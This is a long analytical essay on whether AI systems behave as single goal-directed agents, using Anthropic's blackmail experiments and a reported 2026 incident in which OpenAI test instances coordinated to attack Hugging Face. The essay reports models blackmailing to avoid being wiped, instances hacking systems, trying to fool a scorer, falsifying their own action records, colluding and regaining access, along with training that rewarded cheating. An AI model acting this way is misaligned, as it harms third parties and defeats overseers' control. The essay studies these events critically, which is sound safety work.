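The distinction may matter little to the person receiving the threat. Shanahan and colleagues warn that once an agent can send email or use a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences. And if the network simulates a character who compares options and picks whichever best protects a goal, the system contains something like a classical planner for as long as the role lasts. Which explanation is right still matters for prevention, because it affects whether changing the name, the scene or the training would end the role.

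### Who built the scenario

Critics object to how Anthropic built the scenario, repeatedly revising the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody who could overrule him was reachable, and that his likely successors agreed with him. The commentator 1a3orn, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that the researchers in effect asked for strategic, single-minded pursuit of a goal and then presented it as a discovery.

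The experimenters selected among prompts, much as someone might keep the best of 100 outputs. A 96% blackmail rate shows that a prompt can produce blackmail that often, but not how often a deployed agent would encounter such a prompt.

Anthropic accepts much of the criticism. It says that it forced the models to choose between failing and causing harm. It also says that putting the affair so close to the threat may have encouraged the models to use it, because details introduced in a story usually matter later. It knew of no real deployment in which models had behaved this way, and it found that models preferred ethical options when they had them. It defends the scenarios as an early warning, because agents are gaining autonomy and access to sensitive information.

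Anthropic also replies that it used only its own models when revising the prompts, yet most of the other companies' models blackmailed Kyle too. This is good evidence that the behavior isn't peculiar to Claude, but weaker evidence that the models were pursuing goals, because the other companies' models had probably learned from many of the same stories.

The prompts didn't fully control the outcome, either. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, so the model still did what the prompt had forbidden in over a third of samples.

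### Four questions about Alex

In the main scenario, the system prompt gave the model the goal of serving American interests. When the researchers removed that goal, some models stopped blackmailing and others continued, so part of the motive came from the rest of the scenario or from training. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 differed in this respect, even though both played the same character.

The model searched among its options in its written reasoning, and its list of five options in the desktop run looks much like a planner's. The researchers had already searched over possible scenarios and removed most of the alternatives that would have let Alex avoid both blackmail and the wipe.

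Only the weights and the prompt carried over from one sample to the next, and the threatened wipe would not have changed either. It is therefore unclear what it would have meant for Alex to survive. Shanahan and colleagues note that a character trying to save itself might protect the servers, every running instance, only the current one, or a saved state that someone could restore later. An agent's choice among these would be some evidence of which self, if any, it was trying to preserve.

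Researchers have varied the model, the goal, the name and the post-training, but mostly in separate experiments. They could compare the explanations directly by testing the same model before and after the advice training, under the names Claude and Alex, in both the dramatic and the mundane versions of the scenario. If the training helped only when the prompt used the name Claude, it would have changed the Claude character but left the network able to produce the old one.

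## The Hugging Face incident, with many instances and one project

In July 2026, hundreds of instances that OpenAI was testing separately contacted one another, divided up work and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Nobody had scripted these events, whereas researchers had written the story that each instance faced in the blackmail experiments. If a classical agent was at work, it could have been a single instance, the instance that handed out the most work, the whole group, the weights that most of the instances shared, or the training that had shaped those weights.

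### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any other method. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the required way. OpenAI gives a lower figure of 22%, based on the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved in its own records. Both figures could be right if models had solved some of the impossible tasks by breaking the rules.

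From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of instances, some with enough budget to run for days. One of them concluded that its task was impossible, found a place where other instances could read what it wrote, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 instances had posted there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The instances broke into parts of its systems, and some tested ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

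About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one, which suggests that impossible tasks drove much of what followed.

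### What the instances hoped to find

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. Wijk and colleagues found, however, that the instances on the board had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it. But the instances had read the benchmark's research paper and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of each run and fail any instance that had not used the intended flaw. At Hugging Face they mainly hoped to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

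Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 instances gave for joining during the busiest hour. An instance could have several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Instances out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
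| An assignment from another instance | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other instances | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. The high second figure shows that the first news reports were not entirely wrong. OpenAI's report still describes the instances as looking for solutions.

OpenAI was not using the kind of scorer the instances imagined. The instances could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The attack makes sense only given their false belief about the scorer, like the grid-world moves that were mistakes on the true grid but correct on the decoded map. An observer who compared only actions and results would conclude that the attack served no goal. "Belief" here means only what the instances wrote in their reasoning.

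Their reasoning also shows they knew the attack was outside the task. One wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six instances that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

### What the investigators could see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how it had trained the research model. The three state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, apart from the removals they point out.

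Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, although related activity began earlier and continued afterwards. OpenAI did not ask them to examine how the behaviour arose in training. They also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

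Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the instance it was reading about, and the investigators worry that it made the coordination look more impressive than it was. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

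The investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an instance in their data, so the number of participants is fairly reliable. The accounts of motives and teamwork are less firm because they depend much more on Sol's judgement. The evidence about training comes only from OpenAI, and the investigators did not check it.

### One instance and its own score

The simplest candidate for the classical agent is a single instance whose goal is to pass its own task, and much of the behaviour fits this description. Instances with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass, and some traded favours, each offering to help if the other helped in return.

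The clearest case is an instance called 49903, which invented a way for runs to send information about the scorer to the board after the runs had ended. It prepared an ambitious version for its own run, then estimated that this version would help it in fewer than 5% of cases and had perhaps a 20% risk of ruining its result. It deleted this version minutes before submitting its answer, as an agent that maximised its own expected score would have done.

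Other instances took such risks. They volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, and several runs did end this way. Suppose that an experiment lowers the volunteer's chance of passing by *p* and raises the chance of each of *n* other instances by *d*. An instance that cares only about its own score has no reason to accept if *p* is above 0. An instance that wants as many passes as possible should accept whenever

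$$n\,d > p$$

With *p* = 0.5, *n* = 300 and *d* = 0.01, the group gains three passes on average and loses half of one.

However, many volunteers thought they would fail anyway, because the records of their runs showed that they had already seen the answer. For them *p* was close to 0, so their volunteering is weak evidence of whose score they valued. The behavior of an instance with a large remaining budget is better evidence. It objected that stopping would forfeit its own chance, and it gave way only after others urged it to sacrifice itself and it had concluded its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another instance had promised to run an experiment, tried to postpone it by two hours, and went ahead after receiving a message that the result would save hundreds. In its reasoning, it mentioned both fairness and its own poor prospects.

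Most instances also shared discoveries that could not help their own tasks, and the investigators saw little sign of free-riding. An instance whose only goal was its own score would not have shared so readily. Many instances seem to have had both a desire to pass and an inclination to help others, and the balance between the two varied.

### The instance that gave out work

About ten hours after the board began, a new instance announced that it had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder decided that the newcomer could take over its research and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer called the founder its "predecessor". It had started with only the benchmark task but now had a programme of work that the founder had begun. The goal had passed between them as text, without any change to the weights.

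The newcomer then became a coordinator. While it was active, it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from roughly 20% at first to 5% by 11 July. Some recipients delegated the work further, and in a random sample of 30 instances, 9 had received assignments that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters, which looked for instances with little budget left and pressed them to run risky experiments.

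On a classical reading, the coordinator's goal was a passing score, and it acquired other instances as resources for getting one. It had seen the answer, so it needed to make a forbidden solution look legitimate and to hide what it had seen. The work it assigned mostly served those needs.

But most assignments came from elsewhere, and other instances led the attack on Hugging Face. Only a quarter of the instances that joined in the busiest hour cited an assignment from any instance. The coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs under test, and it apparently lost interest when others found no connection, soon before its transcript ends. The coordinator influenced the project a great deal, but the evidence doesn't support treating the other instances as its tools.

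### The group

If the instances shared a goal, it would be to find a general method that let any of them pass. A shared goal explains their joint research better than separate goals do, because they built tools that no instance needed for its own task and ran experiments whose results only the surviving instances could use. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived instance probably couldn't have reached alone.

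The group also developed rules. An instance could claim ownership of a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, when the owner of a shared file had stopped answering, another instance noticed that the file had disappeared. It weighed the rule that only the owner should write there, announced a countdown and, when no one vetoed the plan, uploaded a replacement, so the job continued while the owner was absent. The owner later returned and thanked the other instance.

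The rules often failed, though. One instance allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before it went ahead with a risky plan. Others ignored requests to hold off or overwrote each other's work, and the coordinator complained of duplicated effort. The instances disagreed about which risks were worth taking, whereas a classical agent would rank outcomes consistently. Determining whether a group with conflicting preferences can have such a ranking requires formal theory.

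The group's existence can also mislead us about its members, because one instance can start a board that hundreds join. The 1,200 participants were at most about 6% of the instances that OpenAI launched. If each of 20,000 instances independently had a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting a board, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a chance of about 98% that at least one would do so.

After that, the instances were no longer independent. Of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours around the start of the main attack, over 90% joined in. Even if isolated instances showed almost no tendency to organise an attack in a test, that result might not predict what thousands of them would do if they could communicate.

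### The shared weights and the training behind them

The weights are a natural candidate because they existed before the group formed. Two days after OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, new instances separately built two boards, about five hours apart. Instances also invented personal mailboxes independently, and they understood terse messages that would have confused an outsider. Shared weights and similar tasks could explain all this even if the instances never passed a plan to each other.

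However, the instances bargained with and distrusted one another, which would be odd if the weights were one agent with one goal. Some adopted digital signatures because any instance could post under another's name. Instances of Sol, which had different weights, joined the same project.

A few instances also refused to do what others were doing. One called the attack malicious and took no part in it. Another took part but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third, which had made the discovery that set off the main attack, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The instance that had proposed the email obeyed. The weights are better described as a set of shared tendencies, which different contexts brought out to different degrees.

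OpenAI traces those tendencies to training inside the agent loop. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In its review, OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messaging stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI had also rewarded models for collaborating through an official tool, and it thinks they carried this habit over to improvised channels.

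On this account, the goal came from a training process that rewarded passing scores, which explains why the instances put satisfying a scorer ahead of using the method they were supposed to use. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the model together with its training process could count as an agent. But the training process did not choose to attack Hugging Face. It could have made the instances likely to choose such an attack without representing Hugging Face or planning anything itself.

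OpenAI's account is plausible but incomplete. Two trends rising together during training don't show which rewards caused the later attack. Rewards for passing its own task also don't explain why an instance would risk failing that task, though rewards for collaboration might. Researchers would need to retrain the model without the collaboration rewards to find out.

The single instance comes closest of the five candidates to the classical planner, since it had aims, compared options and acted on the result. The group matters more for predicting what happened, because it kept projects going after the instances that started them had stopped. Neither had the one stable goal that the theory assumes.

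### A step towards takeover, or a tool obeying orders?

In her own account of the incident, separate from the joint report, Cotra stresses that the instances worked together on ambitious projects that outlasted any one run, and helped one another with no benefit to their own tasks. In the publicly known cases of six months earlier, single agents edited tests or found answer files. She feels that the incident is more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover. She also thinks that within another six months, leading models will probably be able to set up a hidden, unauthorised operation inside an AI company.

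Cotra's reading depends on a project being able to outlast its members and recruit new ones. The handover from founder to coordinator supports this, as does a later episode in OpenAI's report, in which instances of a different internal model found material the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's systems. But the evidence shows no shared aim beyond the tests. The attempts at deception mostly targeted the automated scorer and only rarely people. Cotra acknowledges this, but worries that future agents could turn the same methods on human investigators. "More than halfway" is a judgement rather than a measurement, because nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are. The investigators' remit also excluded the most relevant question, whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

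An essay in Social Europe draws almost the opposite conclusion. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and its proposed test is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The instances kept working on absurd tasks, so the essay concludes that they were dangerous instruments with no agency. It attributes the sacrifices to training in cooperation and the refusals to random variation, since the same models refused in some runs and joined in others.

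The essay's definition is legitimate, but the classical predictions don't depend on it, as Omohundro's chess robot shows. The essay's description of the goal is also doubtful. The instructions required one method and ruled out all others, so the instances were not simply serving the assigned goal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". No one had told them to help strangers with other tasks either, as one instance noted in its reasoning.

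The essay may be right about the refusals, since one outright refusal among hundreds of participants could be chance. But the instance that broke into a company's systems and then vetoed an email was applying a limit, even if an odd one. Researchers could restart such an instance many times from just before its decision and vary how harmful the proposed act was. If refusals became steadily more common as the harm increased, random variation alone would not explain them. This would show a stable limit on conduct, but not a goal that the system originated.

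Parts of the essay still hold. Neither report shows an instance seeking freedom or survival for its own sake, and OpenAI remains responsible for the tests it set up. But Cotra's warning doesn't require agents to invent their own goals, since a goal that came from training without anyone intending it could be enough.

### Four questions about the instances

The tasks came from ExploitGym, and the focus on passing them by any method probably came from training. Later goals came from other instances, through the founder's notes, the coordinator's assignments and the recruiters' appeals. By the time an instance joined the attack, its immediate aim could be several messages removed from anything a person had written.

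Each instance searched by reasoning and by trying things out. Other instances copied the discoveries that worked and dropped most of those that failed, which added a loose form of selection across the group. Nobody compared all the plans and chose the best. The group moved to Hugging Face when one instance posted a success and hundreds of others changed course.

The weights stayed the same from run to run, and the messages and files on the board outlasted the instances that wrote them. Early on 12 July, a large share of the instances, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply. The files remained, but the project depended on having enough instances to read them.

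OpenAI has replaced one part of the system since the incident. It reports that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the scaffold and system prompt of OpenAI's commercial products. The result is preliminary, OpenAI has an interest in it, and it doesn't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the prompt. Still, if the chance of starting a board fell by the same factor, the 98% in the earlier example would drop to about 4%.

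A more revealing change would be to tell the instances, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the answer. An instance pursuing only its own score would submit the answer and stop. One that was also trying to help the group would first post the news on the board. If training had made breaking into systems a habit, some instances would keep doing it even though they no longer needed to.

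## Whether a system of parts must act like one maximiser

The instances that attacked Hugging Face disagreed about which risks were worth taking, so the group had no single ranking of outcomes. Classical theorists expected a capable system not to stay that way, because a system whose preferences don't fit one consistent ranking can accept a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money. They argued that any system that avoids such losses must act as if it maximised a utility function. If they were right, a composite system would come to behave like the classical agent, however many parts it had.

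### Paying to go in circles

Yudkowsky explains the argument with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. They have a mushroom slice and pay a penny to swap it for pineapple. They then swap for onions and back to mushrooms for free, which leaves them with the slice they started with and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the slice and the penny would have been strictly better. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump. No utility function fits these preferences, because onions would have to score higher than themselves.

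The pump works only if the person will pay something for what they prefer. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, however small. The person must also judge each offer on its own, regardless of where the earlier swaps have led. And someone has to make the offers in the right order, which seems unlikely to happen to a very capable machine. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* replies that the pump only reveals an existing fault. If all three slices are on the table, the person will prefer another slice whichever one they take.

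An agent can also waste resources without anyone tricking it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who cares only about saving lives. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more people for less money. To avoid such mistakes, he has to act as if he put one price on a life. Yudkowsky stresses that this doesn't show that Robert has a price in mind, or that he ought to want to save lives.

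A composite system can waste money in the same way. Suppose a scaffold avoids one fault for every $50 it spends on planning and one for every $10 it spends on review. Moving $50 from planning to review would avoid five faults instead of one. An operator who notices this will shift the budget, and the system will begin to look as if a single price on faults guided its spending.

### A utility function for anything

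Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised the bottle-cap problem against this argument. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning that any behaviour, goal-directed or not, maximises some utility function. The pizza eater, for example, may enjoy swapping slices. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* compares this with a traveller who pays to fly away and come home. The traveller ends up in the same place with less money, but the airline hasn't cheated them.

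Shah's logic is sound, and it shows that the money pump is a problem only for a system that cares about where it ends up and doesn't value the route for its own sake. Developers go some way towards creating such a system when they reward finished tasks. A model that goes in circles finishes fewer tasks, so training tends to remove the habit, even though an observer could invent a utility function that favours it. This pushes the model towards caring about outcomes, but the push is only as strong as the training.

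### A planner, a critic and a reviewer

Suppose that three parts of a coding agent have to agree on how to repair the invoices. Plan A patches the date function, plan B rewrites the billing module, and plan C converts the dates when the invoice is printed. Each part ranks the plans consistently:

| Part | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A | B | C |
| Critic | B | C | A |
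| Reviewer | C | A | B |

The scaffold switches plans whenever two of the three parts prefer the new one, and each switch costs $2 in calls to the model. It starts with B and switches to A, which the planner and reviewer prefer. It then switches to C, which the critic and reviewer prefer to A, and back to B, which the planner and critic prefer to C. The system has spent $6 to return to its original plan. Over the three switches, each part got a plan one place higher in its ranking twice and one two places lower once, so none of them gained anything. With a budget of $300, the system could repeat this cycle 50 times without starting the repair, even if no outsider offered it a trade.

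A cycle like this arises in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, so it would occur about 6% of the time if each part ranked the plans at random. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are three or more options, any voting rule that always turns the members' rankings into one consistent ranking must do at least one of three things: override a unanimous preference, let the order of two options depend on how members rank a third, or make one member a dictator.

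A scaffold can still produce a consistent ranking by accepting one of these drawbacks. Suppose it gives each plan 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, and counts the planner's points twice. A gets 5 points, B gets 4 and C gets 3. The system will choose A over B and B over C every time, as a single maximiser would. This consistency comes from whoever wrote the scoring rule, as in AlphaEvolve, where the evaluator determined which programs counted as better.

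If every switch needs the consent of all three parts, the system keeps whatever plan it has, because each plan is one part's first choice and that part will refuse to leave it. Since the system never switches, nobody can money-pump it.

The system prefers neither A nor B, and a small improvement to one of them doesn't change that. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete, which is different from being indifferent. If the scaffold counted everyone's points equally, each plan would get 3, the system would be indifferent, and a $1 discount on A could be enough to make it switch from B. Under the unanimity rule, the critic would still block the switch, because a dollar doesn't change how it ranks the plans.

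An outsider could easily mistake this system's starting option for a goal that it is protecting. Whether it starts with A or B, it will turn down every alternative to that option.

### Gaps in the ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the money-pump argument fails because it can't rule out incomplete preferences. The best-known theorem in this area, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. They apply to lotteries, which are options with known chances of each outcome:

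- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is the same.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

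The theorem is not about waste. Thornley checked the other theorems that writers on AI safety cite and found that none proves that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk a dominated strategy. Omohundro, who seems to have made the claim first, overlooked Completeness. Gustafsson does offer a money pump for each of the four conditions, but the pumps for the other three assume Completeness.

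The pump for Completeness uses a plan A−, which is plan A with an extra $1 of cost. All three parts prefer A to A−, but the system has no preference between B and A, or between B and A−. Suppose it can swap A for B, and then B for A−. If it chooses arbitrarily whenever it has no preference, it may make both swaps and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

However, its preferences don't require it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that the system likes less than one it has already turned down. A system that has given up A for B will then refuse A−. He shows that this policy never requires the system to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can work out what it would choose later.

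In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to follow the policy at the second swap, because A is no longer available and A− is no worse than B. Thornley replies that he is predicting what advanced AI systems will do, which needn't be what ideal rationality requires. This reply works well for software, because a programmer can write the policy into the scaffold. But the policy needs a record of the rejected options, and a new instance has no record unless the scaffold saved one. The system could therefore lose its protection when someone changes its memory.

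### Committees that make agreements

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth used financial markets as an example of a system with incomplete preferences. He argued that a market is very hard to exploit but has no utility function, because its choices depend on how wealth is divided among traders, which depends on past trades. He also showed that, with finitely many options, we can describe any preferences without cycles as those of a committee in which each member has its own utility function and every change needs everyone's consent.

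The description needn't match the system's real parts, so we can't count those parts from the system's choices alone. A committee of two, with one member ranking the plans A, B, C and the other ranking them C, B, A, would also block every switch, and so would make the same choices as the planner, critic and reviewer.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth withdrew part of his claim after the alignment researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that the members of such a committee could all do better by making an agreement in advance. This is possible only if there are two options that every member ranks the same way and a third that the committee can't compare with either. Plans A, B and C don't meet this condition, because the members disagree about the order of every pair. Adding A− changes this, since everyone prefers A to A−.

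Suppose that the scaffold is running 90 similar jobs. In 30 of them it has adopted A− and can switch only to B. In the other 60 it has adopted B and can switch only to A. The planner and reviewer block every switch from A− to B, and the critic blocks every switch from B to A, so nothing changes. The parts could agree instead to allow all the switches from A− to B, and to allow each switch from B to A with probability *p*. To keep the average number of jobs using B the same, they need 60*p* = 30, so *p* is one half:

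| Plan | Jobs without the agreement | Average with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 60 |
| A− | 30 | 0 |

On average, 30 jobs have moved from A− to A, which everyone considers an improvement. The agreement has also removed the gap that kept a utility function from fitting the system's choices among these plans. Wentworth concludes that incomplete preferences tend to be unstable, because the members have a reason to complete them.

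He presents this as an outline and lists several weaknesses, including that the members must expect the same offers and that the value of an option may change with time. Enforcement is also a problem. Whenever a job switches from B to A, the critic's favourite plan is replaced by one it ranks below C, so the critic would do better to break the agreement. In a composite system the scaffold can prevent this, but then the operator decides whether the agreement exists.

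This matters for safety because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist shutdown. An agent that was indifferent about when it shut down might start to resist as soon as staying on offered a small benefit. If its preferences had a gap there, a small benefit would make no difference. Wentworth warns that the plan fails if agents tend to close such gaps. Defenders of incomplete preferences answer that if a designer closes the gaps, a designer can also leave them open. This answer is persuasive only while designers control whether the gaps close and have no strong reason to close them.

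### Competition and long tasks

The writer Gwern Branwen gives designers such a reason in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern argues that agents will win commercially because people are slow. If human review takes a share *h* of the time for each decision, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

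$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If review takes half the time at first (*h* = 0.5), making the machine ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and review then takes 91% of the time. Even an infinitely fast machine would only double the speed. A firm that removes the reviewer escapes this limit, which is a large advantage in a business such as high-speed trading.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments where humans and computers played as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves the computer suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

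Gwern adds that acting makes a system more intelligent, because the system can choose which data to collect and how long to think. An agent can also match any tool by taking no action except answering. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it leaves out the mistakes the agent makes while learning.

These are good reasons to expect less human review, but they don't show that the remaining parts will share a goal. At the software company described earlier, AI reviewers took over much of the work when human review declined, so the composite system kept a separate reviewer. The three-part agent would be at a competitive disadvantage if it spent $300 returning to plans it had already rejected, but its operator could prevent this with a rule against returning to a rejected plan. The agent would then stop wasting money, but its final choice would still depend on which plan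 it started with.

In 2023, Soares gave a different argument, that the ability to complete long tasks goes together with wanting things. A long project meets unforeseen obstacles, and a system that succeeds anyway must keep finding new ways to reach the same result. By "wanting", Soares meant this persistent behaviour, whatever is happening inside the system. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that AIs tend to become "more driven" as developers train them to be more effective. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

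The argument has more force for composite systems than the money pump does, because it requires only one result that the system keeps returning to, rather than a complete ranking of outcomes. But the persistence could belong to the whole system and to no single part, for example if a scaffold restarts a failed job with a fresh instance until the tests pass. The persistence could also end with the job. Someone who wants an invoice corrected needs a system that keeps trying until the invoice is right, but doesn't need it to keep pursuing goals afterwards.

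### Services that stay separate

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not be a single agent. He expected developers to build many services, each with a limited task, such as designing a part or checking a proof. Together, these services could do whatever a general agent could, including developing better services. Drexler also pointed out that a group of agents that each maximise a utility function needn't maximise one as a group, because there is no standard way to add up their utilities. For example, a planner, a critic and a reviewer could each maximise a utility function without the three together maximising one.

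Drexler did not claim that this makes dangerous agents impossible. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as taking the importance of "agent-focused concerns" for granted. Drexler's argument is about what people need to build, while Gwern's is about what will sell. They could both be right if firms connect specialised services into a loop that runs without people, because the system would have separate parts, as Drexler expected, and act without review, as Gwern expected.

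How separate the parts remain depends on how they communicate. The ExploitGym instances started as separate runs and ended up sharing projects. Giving each service a limited task is therefore not enough to keep it from joining a larger effort. The operator must also control what passes between services and what they can save.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), reject the search for a single agent. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to machines, in particular social settings, not something an individual has more or less of. They borrow a division of agency into flexibility, which covers controlling, designing and anticipating the effects of behaviour, and accountability, which covers being open to praise or blame and having rights and duties. Five of the six 1990s definitions of AI agents they examined placed agency in an individual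 and left out accountability.

The critic in the three-part agent can block a plan, but nobody can sue the critic if a plan that goes ahead corrupts the billing records. The operator and the developers are responsible for the damage. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies benefit from calling their products agents, because the word can shift blame onto a neural network. Their argument about responsibility is strong, and it doesn't depend on how the three parts vote.

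This argument is less convincing as a reply to the classical predictions, because those are about behaviour. The majority system will keep cycling through the same options whether or not anyone calls it an agent. Even if agency isn't a quantity, a system's score for goal-directedness on a given task can still rise.

### Which predictions need one goal

Some classical predictions depend only on strong selection towards a measure. The warning about misspecified goals is one of them, so it applies to a loop like AlphaEvolve's even if the loop's parts share no other goal.

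Selection can also produce a tendency to gather resources. Suppose that an operator tries many versions of a scaffold, and 1% of them happen to request extra computing power. These versions complete 60% of their tasks, and the others complete 50%. If the operator copies versions in proportion to their success, the odds of finding a resource-hungry one grow by a factor of 1.2 each round:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ rounds} = \frac{1}{99} \times 1.2^{\,n}$$

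After 25 rounds they make up about half of all versions, and after 50 rounds about 99%, although no part of any version needs to want computing power. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* suggested that AI safety needs results like this, which show what tendencies selection favours, more than it needs proofs about rational agents. But selection favours only what has worked in the tasks tried so far, whereas Bostrom's agents could recognise the value of a resource they had never used.

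An agent that resists shutdown to achieve something later must have an aim about the future, but not every part has to share it. If the three-part agent keeps running unless all its parts agree to stop, one part with such an aim can keep it running. If it stops unless all of them agree to continue, one part that prefers stopping can end the run. The parts could have the same preferences in both cases, so whether the system resisted would depend on the voting rule.

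To protect a goal from change, a system must keep the same goal long enough to defend it. The unanimity system only appears to protect a goal, and an operator can test this by installing a different plan and seeing whether the system defends that one too. Hubinger and colleagues' prediction about learned optimizers could be true of the planner alone, however the three parts vote.

A unified goal matters most to the prediction that a system will give up present rewards across many tasks to gain power it can use later. The planner might accept a failed repair today in exchange for access next month, but the critic, the reviewer and later instances that had no part in the decision would all have to go along with it. They could do this if they shared a goal, or if an agreement bound them just as firmly.
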